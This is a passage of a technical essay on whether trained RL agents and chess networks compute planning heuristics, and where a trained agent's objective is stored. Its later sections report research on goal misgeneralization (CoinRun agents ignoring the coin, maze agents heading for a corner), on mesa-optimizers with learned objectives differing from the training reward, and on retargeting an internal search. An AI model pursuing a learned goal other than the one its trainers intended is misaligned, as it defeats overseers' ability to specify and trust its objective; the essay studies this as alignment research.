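In the episode that Naderi and colleagues plot, the critic's value starts high, falls quickly as the agent earns achievements, and then stays near zero. They suspected that the critic uses the inventory to estimate how far the episode has progressed. To test this, they took one observation from 20% of the way through each test episode and another from 80%, and swapped their inventories. The later inventory lowered the value of both observations in 89.1% of the 10,000 pairs. If the direction of the inventory's effect were random in each pair, this would happen at most half the time.

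The inventory is a good clue to past achievements. An agent that holds an iron pickaxe must have earned at least nine of them: collecting wood, stone, coal and iron, placing a table and a furnace, and making all three pickaxes. But the inventory doesn't show whether the agent has eaten a cow or woken up, so the critic cannot get an exact count from it.

Planners also use counts of this kind. The simplest is the number of unsatisfied goals, the crude relaxation that Gomoluch and colleagues' network reproduced on the Transport domain. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) describes a better version that counts the landmarks still to be achieved. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (2011) defines a landmark as a fact that must be true at some point in every plan, so every goal is a landmark. In Crafter, having an iron pickaxe is a landmark for collecting a diamond. Most of the diamond's landmarks are also achievements,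 so counting landmarks and counting achievements give largely the same result.

In Crafter, the agent gets a reward for each goal, so fewer remaining goals mean less reward to come and a lower value. This is the opposite of the earlier examples, where the agent gets a penalty for every step and the value rises as fewer goals remain.

Counting the remaining goals can explain only part of the critic's output. In another episode shown in the paper, the agent has almost every achievement except the diamond by step 300 and finds the diamond at step 610. A goal count would be at least 1 until then. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 310 steps away is worth only about 0.04, even if the agent is certain to get it. The expected value is lower still because, as *TPPO* (2026) explains, PPO's critic estimates what the current policy will achieve, and this policy usually fails to find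 a diamond. A value near zero can therefore mean that few goals remain, that they are far away, or that the agent is unlikely to reach them.

The swap also changes all 12 inventory entries at once, so the critic might be using a fuller inventory as a sign of a later stage. Changing single items would help separate the two explanations. No other achievement requires a wood sword, so having one mainly indicates that one fewer achievement remains. Adding the sword should therefore lower the value from a critic that counts remaining achievements, while adding a second piece of wood should not, because the second piece earns no achievement.

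### Diamonds, iron and plants

To test whether the critic has learned the prerequisites, Naderi and colleagues took states from just before the agent collected its first diamond of an episode. They made four versions of each state, with and without the diamond and with and without the iron pickaxe. The version with both should have the highest value. They left out states in which the agent had the materials to make a new pickaxe, since it might have replaced the missing one.

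| Version that should rank highest | States tested | Critic agrees | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond visible, iron pickaxe in inventory | 3,483 | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron visible, stone pickaxe in inventory | 6,567 | 87.67% | 25% |
| Ripe plant instead of unripe plant | 1,883 | 99.31% | 50% |

The scores also rose during training at about the time the agent learned to collect each item, which suggests that they reflect learning rather than the network's architecture. All these results come from a single training run.

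The critic's value estimate was on average 0.652 higher for a ripe plant than for an unripe one, although eating a ripe plant for the first time earns 1 point. An unripe plant may ripen later, which would narrow the gap. The critic's input also doesn't show whether the agent has already eaten a plant in this episode.

These results rule out a critic that only counts goals, because such a count would not depend on whether a diamond is within reach. They do not distinguish the delete relaxation from a full model of the game. The relaxation keeps all preconditions, so a relaxed plan also needs an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond. The tested states make the two especially hard to tell apart, because the relaxation goes wrong when one action makes a fact false and a later action needs that fact, and here the agent is already facing the diamond and needs only one more action. A critic that had only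 learned to add about one point whenever a diamond and an iron pickaxe appear together would also fit these results.

The method failed for stone. The critic usually gives a state with visible stone and a wood pickaxe a lower value than the same state without the pickaxe. This may be correct, because a missing pickaxe suggests that the agent has yet to earn the reward for making one. It would be an error for a planner, since an extra tool can't make the remaining goals harder to reach. A fairer test would compare how much visible stone adds to the value with the pickaxe and without it, which would largely cancel out the effect of the pickaxe itself.

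### Thirst, health and lava

Naderi and colleagues used this kind of comparison for water and food. They measured how much visible water adds to the value when the agent's health is 2 or 9 and its drink level is 0 or 9. Water should add most when both are low, and it did in 82.25% of 9,473 states. The result for cows and hunger was 83.24%.

A delete relaxation could produce the same ranking. Suppose it represents each health point as a fact, so the agent can gain health but never lose it. Water would then be useful to a thirsty agent with low health, which must drink before it can recover, but useless to one with full health. Comparing only states with full health would be more informative. In the real game, an agent with full health benefits more from water when it is thirsty than when it has just drunk, because thirst will soon reduce its health. In this relaxation, water is useless in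 both cases. The experiment includes these states, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

The way episodes end is weak evidence that the critic does take future losses into account. The agent walked into lava in 69.0% of the test episodes, and in 78.0% of those in which it had collected a diamond. Just before it entered the lava, the critic's value was negative in 71.84% of cases, and food, drink or energy was at 2 or below in 99.2%. Only lost health earns negative reward, so a relaxation in which health never falls would not give any state a negative value. The evidence is weak because the paper doesn't report how far below zero these values were, and small errors around zero would also produce negative values.

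Hafner gave death no separate penalty because the agent is already penalized for losing health. In the version used here, lava ends the episode without that health penalty. Once few achievements are within reach, the agent can expect little except hunger and injury. Even if it later regains a lost health point, discounting makes the result a net loss.

In PPO, the policy chooses every action, including the step into lava, and the critic only affects how training changes the policy. Suppose the critic's value for a state is −0.2 and the agent steps into lava from there. The episode ends with a reward of 0, which is 0.2 higher than the critic's estimate, so PPO makes that step more likely.

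When Naderi and colleagues trained a new agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped ending episodes this way and became much better at collecting diamonds and eating plants. This fits their view that the original agent had learned to end an episode when it expected to lose reward by continuing. But the penalty would also teach an agent to avoid lava it had been entering by accident, and the critic's value was not negative in about 28% of the cases.

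The critic doesn't choose actions, so it can also contain information that the policy doesn't use. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, the policy proposed four actions at each step, and a copy of the environment simulated the result of each. The success rate was 70.4% when the agent took the action whose next state had the highest value, 56.9% when it took a majority vote among the four, and 54.4% when the policy proposed only one action. So even if a critic ranks diamonds correctly, the policy may not use that knowledge.

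### One piece of iron for two tools

Crafter's recipes allow a test that does distinguish the delete relaxation from a full model. *CrafterDojo* (2025) lists an iron pickaxe and an iron sword as each using up one wood, one coal and one iron. In the delete relaxation, making the pickaxe does not use up the iron, so one piece is enough for both tools. *A Hybrid LP-RPG Heuristic for Modelling Numeric Resource Flows in Planning* (Coles, Coles and colleagues, 2014) calls this problem resource persistence. Its example is Settlers, a planning domain about extracting and refining materials. Once two units of every resource exist, no relaxed plan needs to produce more unless it has to build a ship.

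Suppose the Crafter agent stands beside a crafting table and a furnace with plenty of wood and coal but no iron pickaxe. An experimenter edits its inventory to include one or two pieces of iron, with or without an iron sword. The table shows the discounted reward from the iron tools the agent has yet to make, assuming that it makes the first one immediately and that finding more iron and making the other would take 100 steps.

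| Iron in inventory | Iron sword already made? | Full model | Delete relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 1.37 | 1.99 |
| 2 | no | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 1 | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the full model, a second piece of iron adds 0.62 to the value if the agent still needs both tools and nothing if it already has the sword. In the delete relaxation, it adds nothing in either case. The states with the sword serve as a control because this critic tends to assign lower values as the inventory fills up. That tendency should affect both comparisons about equally, so subtracting one from the other should largely remove it. Removing all the iron would also test whether the critic responds to iron at all, since doing so lowers the value in both models.

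The trained agent made each of these tools in more than 96% of episodes, so its critic was trained on many cases in which one piece of iron was not enough. If the second piece added nothing to the critic's value, that would be strong evidence for a delete relaxation, because training on real outcomes pushes the critic towards the full model's answer. If it added about 0.6, the critic would not be using the delete relaxation here, but it might be using another one. Coles and colleagues' heuristic tracks how much of each resource a plan uses up but ignores the order of the actions. A critic that worked this way would still value the second piece of iron correctly, so detecting its error would take a different edit, one that changes only the order in which the agent can do things.

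## Chess networks whose value estimate guides a search

Unlike the Crafter agent's critic, the value estimate in AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero helps choose every move. DeepMind trained AlphaZero by having it play against itself, and Leela is an open-source chess engine based on the same design. Both programs search ahead from the current position. Where the search stops, they use the value estimate instead of searching the rest of the game, just as a planner uses a heuristic.

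### How the search uses the value

A single network produces two outputs for each position. The policy gives every legal move a probability, and the value v predicts the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The search, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes for AlphaZero's Go-playing predecessor, repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, follow moves through the positions already examined. Favor moves with a high average value, a high policy probability or few visits so far.
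2. On reaching a new position, add it to the tree.
3. Run the network on the new position to get its value and its move probabilities.
4. Pass the value back along the path and update each move's visit count and average value. The sign flips at every turn, because a good result for one player is a bad one for the other.

If a move has three visits with an average value of 0.2 and the next visit returns −0.6, the average drops to 0. After many rounds, the program plays the move with the most visits. It ran 800 rounds per move in the training runs studied in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021). The final results of these self-play games serve as training targets for the value, and the visit counts as targets for the policy.

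The value estimates the average result of the game, not the distance to a win. A position with a forced checkmate is worth 1 whether the mate takes two moves or forty. With perfect play on both sides, every position would be worth exactly −1, 0 or 1. The network gives values in between because the players in its training games make mistakes. If positions of some kind lead to a win in 50% of games, a draw in 30% and a loss in 20%, the correct prediction is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. There is also no single plan whose length the value could estimate, because the opponent chooses every other move.

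### Relaxing a game with an opponent

In a problem with one agent, dropping a constraint can lower the optimal cost but not raise it. In a two-player game, the effect depends on whose constraint is dropped. Extra options for White cannot lower the position's value for White, because White can ignore them, and extra options for Black cannot raise it. If both players get extra options, the value can move in either direction. A delete relaxation of chess, in which pieces of both colors remain on every square they have visited, would therefore give no bound on the position's value.

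The nearest thing to a relaxation in conventional chess programs is the null move, in which a player passes and the opponent moves twice. *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (David-Tabibi and Netanyahu, 2008) describes how a program passes, searches the resulting position less deeply than usual, and treats the result as a lower bound on the original position's value. This assumes that the best legal move is better than passing. If this bound is so good that the opponent would never have allowed the position, the program stops examining it.

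Making the null-move search three turns shallower instead of one cut the positions examined from 11 billion to 0.86 billion, on 138 test positions searched ten turns deep. The number of test positions solved fell from 71 to 65. The reduction in positions examined comes from the shallower search, because passing a turn does not simplify the game.

The assumption behind the null move fails in zugzwang, where every legal move makes the player's position worse. Suppose White has a king on d5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a king on f4 and a pawn on e5. Each king defends its own pawn and attacks the other. Whoever has to move must abandon their pawn and will lose, so the true value for that player is −1. If that player could pass once, the opponent would have to abandon their pawn instead, and the value would be 1. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu point out that the null-move value is an upper bound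 in such positions. Pearl's proof guarantees the direction of a relaxation's error in every problem, whereas the direction of the null move's error depends on an assumption about chess that is usually true.

Counting material is a different kind of estimate. Beginners learn to value a pawn at 1, a knight or bishop at 3, a rook at 5 and a queen at 9, and to compare the two players' totals. In the zugzwang example, the difference is 0 whoever is to move. No easier version of chess gives this number as its result, unless we invent a game that ends immediately and scores each player by the pieces on the board. That game would be as trivial as the shortcut relaxation, which also has the answer written into its rules. A count of unsatisfied goals, by contrast, comes from a relaxation.

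### Which human concepts predict AlphaZero's value

In a shorter version of their paper, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tried to predict AlphaZero's value from concepts that human players use. They scored 100,000 positions from human games on each concept and fitted the formula

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

where each c is a concept's score, each w is its weight, b is a constant, and tanh squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1. They repeated this for copies of the network saved at different stages of training.

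The first set of concepts was the difference between the players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 of the million training steps, the weights were close to the piece values that beginners learn. The second set consisted of six scores from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with a hand-written evaluation function:

| Concept | Its weight during training |
|---|---|
| Material | Above zero by 2,000 steps |
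| Space (control of territory) | Different from zero by 2,000 steps |
| King safety, threats, mobility | Different from zero only after 8,000 steps, with large increases from 32,000 |
| Imbalance (which combinations of pieces each side has) | Small at 32,000 steps, then back to about zero |

Early in training, material was the main predictor of the value, and the other concepts became important later. This does not show that the network computes the value by adding up these concepts. Having more material helps a player win, so any good prediction of the result will correlate with material.

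The paper's main text does not report how much of the value the six concepts explain together, but other results suggest that they leave out a lot. For most concepts, the accuracy of linear probes stopped rising around layer 10 of the network's 20. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the later layers either select moves or compute something outside their set of concepts. They also broke down each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns without using human concepts, and could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* looks for concepts in the network that human players do not have.

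Looking ahead may be part of what is missing. Suppose the search stops just after White's queen has captured a defended rook. White is five points ahead on material but will lose the queen next turn, so an accurate value must account for Black's reply. McGrath and colleagues found signs of this when they used a probe to predict Stockfish's score from AlphaZero's activations. The most extreme errors included 12 positions that the probe rated better for White than Stockfish did, and White could take Black's queen in all 12. The network also seems to represent whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move, and probes for this became more accurate from layer to layer.

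### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests for look-ahead by intervening on Leela's network with the outside search turned off. This version of Leela is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can edit the activations for one square at a time.

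Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning first move. They kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, since these are the most likely to require look-ahead. In one example, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third.

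For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered position that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into Leela's run on the original. If Leela looks ahead, the square where the third move will land should affect its choice of first move, even though nothing has happened there yet. In layer 10, replacing that square's activations lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

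Three further results support this:

- One attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting that single connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections all at once had a much smaller effect.
- Other heads follow the movement rules of a particular piece. When the researchers stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of its destination, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested.
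- A probe predicted the destination of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

The destination of the opponent's reply, the second move, had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues offer two explanations: the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, and removing the opponent's best reply from the calculation would not make a good first move look any worse. The experiment therefore could not detect whether the network takes the reply into account or ignores it, as in the null-move relaxation, where one side moves twice while the other does nothing.

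### What later studies added

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. The effects weakened with distance, and the seventh move seemed close to the network's limit. In positions with two roughly equal lines of play, disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, which suggests that it compares them. Probes could find the opponent's moves in the activations, but replacing the activations on the squares of those moves again had no significant direct effect. Cruz could not determine whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

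Even if the network looks ahead, its final choice of move may not depend on the result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela would choose if the network stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects, so the network was still looking ahead. The final layers had shifted towards safer moves. Steering the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats led the network to solve 71.7% of the puzzles.

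These puzzles also give rare evidence about the value output. In 97.0% of them, the network valued the position after the correct move more highly than the one after the move it had chosen. The value therefore seems less affected by the preference for safe moves, although the network was also evaluating positions one move further on. Most of the puzzles involve a sacrifice later in the line, where a material count would mislead. However, 77.9% of the correct first moves are captures, so counting material right after the first move would often favor them too.

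Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke down a newer Leela network's activations into features, many of which correspond to recognizable chess ideas. The features that mattered most for the network's top two moves overlapped by only 7.05% on average, so the network seems to evaluate candidate moves largely in parallel.

In one position, White's queen can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7. One feature in the network marks the squares that an opponent's rook defends along its row. When Lin and colleagues activated this feature on h7, as if a rook defended the pawn, the network's probability for the mating move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. This is evidence against a simplified problem in which the opponent never replies, because defending the pawn matters only if the opponent can recapture.

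The same position also shows how far the network is from an exact search. A one-move search would find the checkmate, but the network gave a higher probability, 35.8%, to a pawn capture. Removing the white pawn on g2, which is irrelevant to the mate, raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7%.

### Blocking the opponent's reply

Most of this evidence is about Leela's choice of move, not its value estimate, as with the plans that researchers read from the Sokoban network. Leela's value and policy outputs use the same final layer, so the results of look-ahead could reach both. But Cruz found that probes for future moves became much less accurate at that layer, so the value estimate may depend on look-ahead only indirectly, or not at all.

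If the value estimate depends on the moves that follow, a fixed table of features is the wrong description of it, because the weight of a piece or square would change with those moves. Looking three moves ahead and scoring the result solves a simpler game that stops after three moves. But shortening the game gives neither player extra options, so it is not a relaxation, and the shorter game's result is not a bound on the true value.

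Zugzwang positions are a simple way to test the network's value estimates. In the example with two kings and two pawns, a material count gives 0, a relaxation that lets the player pass gives 1, and the correct value is −1. Tables of perfect play cover all positions with up to seven pieces, so a researcher could check thousands of zugzwangs. A correct estimate would rule out the material count and the relaxation for those positions, but the network could have learned to recognize common zugzwangs without looking ahead.

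A more informative experiment would intervene on the network and record the value instead of the chosen move. It needs two kinds of position. In the first, a sacrifice wins because the opponent has no good reply. In the second, the same kind of sacrifice would win if not for one reply that refutes it. The second kind avoids the problem in Jenner and colleagues' experiment, because removing a refutation should make a bad move look good. The three possible methods predict different results:

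| What the researcher blocks | Fixed features | Relaxation in which the opponent skips a turn | Look-ahead that includes replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The third move, where the sacrifice works | no change | value falls | value falls |
| The refuting reply, where the sacrifice fails | no change | no change | value rises |

The researcher would block a move by cutting the connections that carry information from its destination square to the first move's destination square. A general feature such as king safety might also depend on some of those connections, so the value could rise only because the opponent's defense now seems weaker. As a control, the researcher would cut the corresponding connections for a defending move that does not refute the sacrifice. If the network looks ahead, the value should rise clearly more when the refuting reply is blocked.

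## What the answer implies about where an agent's objective is stored

In a planner, the goal and the heuristic are separate, so a user can get a different result just by changing the list of goal facts. Training does not guarantee this separation. A trained network might represent its goal separately and apply a general rule to it, or the goal and the rule might be inseparable in its weights. Anyone who wants to identify or change an agent's goal needs to know which is the case.

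### Why training might produce a general search

Writing as johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, John Wentworth argued that trained systems will tend to keep the two apart. He expects them to develop a general-purpose search, which takes in any goal from a wide range and returns a plan for reaching it. His argument has five steps:

1. Training favors compact solutions. The fewer parameters a solution needs, the more of them can vary without affecting it. It therefore takes up more of the space of possible settings, and training is more likely to find it.
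2. An agent that faces varied problems needs general methods, and a few general parts are more compact than many specialized ones.
3. A good way to solve a large problem is to search for solutions to its subproblems. Each subproblem has its own goal, so the most compact design is one search that accepts any goal.
4. Such a search needs heuristics to be efficient, and relaxation can generate them for any problem. For example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store might first find a free hour and ignore everything else.
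5. Heuristics depend on the environment more than on the goal. If time is scarce, choosing the hour first is also a good way to plan a workout or a meeting.

Ivan Vendrov, who had earlier argued that training does not select for inner search, conceded in the comments that the existence of relaxation was a strong argument against his view. But he disputed the first step. Weight decay, which shrinks weights towards zero during training, favors solutions with small weights, and he saw no reason why those should also have short descriptions. He added that if most parameters were free to vary, a model like GPT-3 should be compressible by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice compression beyond about a factor of 2 caused large losses.

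Lucius Bushnaq replied that the two kinds of simplicity may be roughly equivalent. By his calculations, solutions that use fewer independent features tolerate larger changes to their weights, which makes them easier for training to find. He also thought that a factor of 2 was already a lot, and noted that the free directions may be combinations of parameters, so nobody can exploit them by deleting individual parameters. This exchange left the first step unsettled, but Thane Ruthenis offered a reason that does not depend on it: agents often face problems unlike any they have met before, and memorized answers are useless there. Wentworth agreed that his essay had missed this point.

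Even if training favors compact solutions, the most compact one isn't necessarily a search. In the Blocksworld task of clearing one block, a network that learns the short formula for the true cost needs neither a search nor a relaxation. Wentworth's argument is more convincing for agents trained on many kinds of problem than for the single-game agents that researchers have examined most closely.

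### The rule can stay the same when the goal changes

The fifth step is compatible with distances depending on the goal, because the rule for computing them can stay the same when the goal changes. In a corridor with one target in cell t, the distance from cell x is |x − t|. Moving the target from cell 5 to cell 1 changes the distance from every cell except cell 3, but the formula is the same. It depends on the environment and would fail in a maze, but it works for any target in the corridor.

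However, a network only needs this general rule if the target moves during training. If the target is always in cell 5, the simpler formula 5 − x gives the same values. The goal is then a constant inside the rule, and an experimenter has no separate place to enter a new one. The first step of Wentworth's argument is compactness, which here favors a network that cannot change its goal.

A general rule can also be accurate for one goal and poor for another. In the original corridor example, the delete relaxation was exact for cells 4 and 5 but two steps too low for cells 1 and 5. Leon Lang raised a related difficulty in the comments. Whoever is told to "relax the problem" must already know which constraints to drop.

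### A wrong heuristic with and without a goal test

How much a wrong heuristic matters depends on how the agent uses it. Suppose the robot starts in cell 3 and its only target is in cell 5, but its heuristic still gives the distance to an old target in cell 1:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distance to the target | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Heuristic | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

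From cell 3, A* compares the g + h of cell 2 (1 + 1 = 2) with that of cell 4 (1 + 3 = 4). It expands cell 2, then cell 1 (2 + 0 = 2). Cell 1 has the lowest possible heuristic estimate, but it fails the goal test, which checks whether the robot is in cell 5. The search then expands cell 4 and reaches cell 5, which passes. The robot gets the correct plan, two steps to the right, but the wrong heuristic made the search expand four states instead of two.

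Now suppose the robot has no search and moves to the neighboring cell with the lowest estimate, stopping when neither neighbor has a lower estimate than its current cell. It walks to cell 2, then to cell 1, and stays there. Nothing in this agent refers to cell 5, so its objective is in effect to reach cell 1.

A wrong heuristic can also make A* return a longer plan. Suppose the estimate for cell 4 is 8, and a three-step detour leads from cell 3 to cell 5 through squares with an estimate of 0. A* reaches cell 5 by the detour, with a total of 3 + 4 = 7, before it expands cell 4, with a total of 1 + 8 = 9. The plan takes three steps from cell 3 to cell 5 instead of two, but it still ends at the target.

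The goal test guarantees only that any plan the search returns ends in a state that passes. A search discards any state with an infinite estimate, so a heuristic that wrongly marks a state as hopeless can make the search miss the only route to the goal. In a large problem, a poor heuristic can also slow the search so much that it never finishes. And if many states pass the goal test, the heuristic influences which of them the search finds first.

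The way a heuristic simplifies the problem also matters for an agent without a goal test. The delete relaxation changes what actions do but not the goal, so h⁺ is zero only when every goal fact is true, although an agent that follows h⁺ may get stuck before reaching such a state. Abstraction can treat other states as goal states and give them an estimate of zero too. An agent that always makes the move with the lowest value in the corner table for Rubik's cube would solve the corners and then stop, almost always with the edges still scrambled. Korf's search used the same table with a goal test and solved the whole cube.

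### Searches that stop before the goal

Many systems fall between these two cases because they search only part of the way and then rely on an estimate, as AlphaZero and Leela do in chess.

Planners that use a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions, often have the same limitation. In *When More Planning Hurts* (2026), the user supplies the goal as an image. A network called an encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, and the planner searches for actions whose predicted outcome has an encoding as close as possible to the goal's. The objective is therefore partly in the goal image and partly in the encoder, which determines which outcomes count as close.

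More search may not make up for a poor estimate in such a system. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) compared planners that repeatedly improve a short plan. On every task tested, two rounds of improvement toward a nearby intermediate target gave better results than 30 rounds toward the final goal. When a plan is too short to reach the goal, where it leads depends on how the planner measures progress.

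The next table shows where each system discussed so far stores its objective and what someone would have to change to give it a new one.

| System | How it chooses actions | Where the objective is | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner using A* | Search with a goal test | Goal facts in the input | The goal facts |
| Graph network for Blocksworld, without search | Best Q-value | Goal facts in the input, interpreted by the weights | The goal facts, if the weights generalize to the new goal |
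| DeepCubeA | Search with a goal test | The test, outside the network | The test, and the network too if the search is to finish |
| Leela | Search that usually stops early | The rules of chess and the value and policy weights | The rules and the weights |
| Sokoban network | Policy | Probably activations at the targets and the weights that respond to them | Those activations or weights |
| Crafter agent | Policy | The policy's weights | The policy's weights |

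The critic is not in the last two rows. In both systems it only affects training, so deleting it afterwards would not change any moves. Even if the critic solved a relaxed problem perfectly, that would not show that the policy has the same objective.

### When the actor and the critic have different objectives

An experiment with the video game CoinRun shows such a difference. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to run through levels full of obstacles and enemies, using PPO, the same algorithm used for the Crafter agent. The agents were rewarded only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization,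 which means that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one it was trained on.

They then examined the critic on 950 images, with and without a coin in view. Its value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no noticeable difference. To test whether the agent was also heading for the wall, they made the wall permeable. The critic's value peaked just before the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stayed there. The agent instead ran through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

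The reward was for the coin, but the critic had learned to value the wall and the policy had learned to move right. During training, all three led to the same place. Langosco and colleagues point out that a policy could misgeneralize in this way even if its critic had learned the true value function.

The critic's error also differs from that of a relaxation, because the critic has replaced the goal, whereas a relaxation keeps the goal and drops constraints. If the coin is 3 steps away and the wall is 20, a critic that estimates the distance to the wall gives about 20 steps. No relaxation can give more than 3, because the real route to the coin is still available in the relaxed problem. An abstraction that ignores the coin's position wouldn't produce this error either. It would merge each state with one in which the agent is already at the coin, so its estimate would be zero everywhere.

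More varied training reduced the problem. Placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. In Shah, Varma and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them wherever they were. These results fit the corridor example, in which a network needs to represent the target's position only if the target moves.

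### Moving the cheese inside a maze network

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of these agents. During its training, the cheese had always been in the top right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the two routes split, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. Guessing every time that the agent would reach it was 71.4% accurate.

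The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network mark the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with activations from a different maze. If the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. If it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly through the position of the cheese.

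The researchers could also send the agent to a new place by raising a single activation, out of 32,768, at the corresponding position. They measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step along the direct path to the new place, which makes long and short paths comparable. Averaged over all squares of 13 × 13 mazes, the result was 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all 11. At 0.695 per step, the agent would follow a ten-step path without a mistake only about 3% of the time. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must also detect cheese in other ways. The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner.

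Mini and colleagues describe the network's goals as redundant, distributed and retargetable. But the cheese channels may be closer to perception than to an objective. Editing them makes the network respond as if the cheese were somewhere else, while whatever makes it approach cheese remains in the later weights. Subtracting cheese-related activity often had the same effect as removing the cheese, which supports this reading. They could redirect the agent because one of its goals was to reach an object whose position they could fake. The pull towards the corner was harder to remove. Adding a "top right" vector to the activations strengthened it, but subtracting the vector did not weaken it.

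### Is the Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimizer for a trained system that is itself an optimizer. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because only its designer searched. The objective a mesa-optimizer uses in its search is its mesa-objective. An outside observer can infer only a behavioral objective, the one the system's actions appear to serve.

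Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer does not depend on how good its heuristic is. A* with a poor heuristic is an optimizer, and the robot that walks to cell 1 by following stored numbers is at most a borderline case. An agent that runs no search outside its value function can still be an optimizer if the value function itself contains a search. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of TreeQN, a network designed to calculate its Q-values with a tree search.

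Taufeeque and colleagues claim their Sokoban network shows that mesa-optimizers exist in agents. The evidence for an internal search is good, because the network extends and prunes competing routes. The routes are also separate enough from the rest of the network that the researchers could improve the search directly. After they multiplied the route-extending kernels by 1.4, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level, though it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

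The evidence for an explicitly represented objective is weaker. The positive activations at targets represent which squares a box should reach, but nothing in the route activations represents the reward's penalty for each step. Training selected the network for taking short routes, but no known part of its search scores a route by its length.

Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge the difference, call it benign, and treat it as a case of a learned value function departing from the training reward. It could equally mean that part of the objective is not in a value function. I would therefore call the network a mesa-optimizer for getting boxes onto targets, but not for the full reward. CoinRun doesn't help answer this question, because an agent can pursue the wrong goal without any internal search, and Langosco and colleagues say they did not test for internal search.

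### Retargeting the search

If a trained system contains a general search with a separate goal, researchers could replace the goal and keep the rest. Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). The proposal assumes that the system develops a search that accepts different goals, and that it has an internal concept for something we would want it to pursue, such as what its user intends. Researchers would find both and make that concept the search's goal. This would solve what Hubinger and colleagues call the inner alignment problem, a mismatch between the training objective and the system's own. Researchers would still have to choose the right target, and Wentworth did not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence.

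In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, objected that changing the goal of an A* search is not enough, because its heuristic would still be for the old goal. In the corridor example, the search tested for cell 5 while its heuristic was for cell 1, which led to two extra expansions. Larger problems can require far more extra work. In the 15-puzzle, even replacing a good heuristic with a weaker one for the same goal multiplied the number of positions generated by about 10,000.

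Wentworth answered that relaxation would generate a new heuristic for the new goal. Shah asked why a system that only ever had one goal would not learn heuristics specific to that goal. Wentworth replied that a search which calls itself on subproblems has a new goal at each call, so training would need to keep it general. Researchers would replace only the goal of the outermost call. Shah accepted that a trained system could have this design, but still expected real systems to be more specialized.

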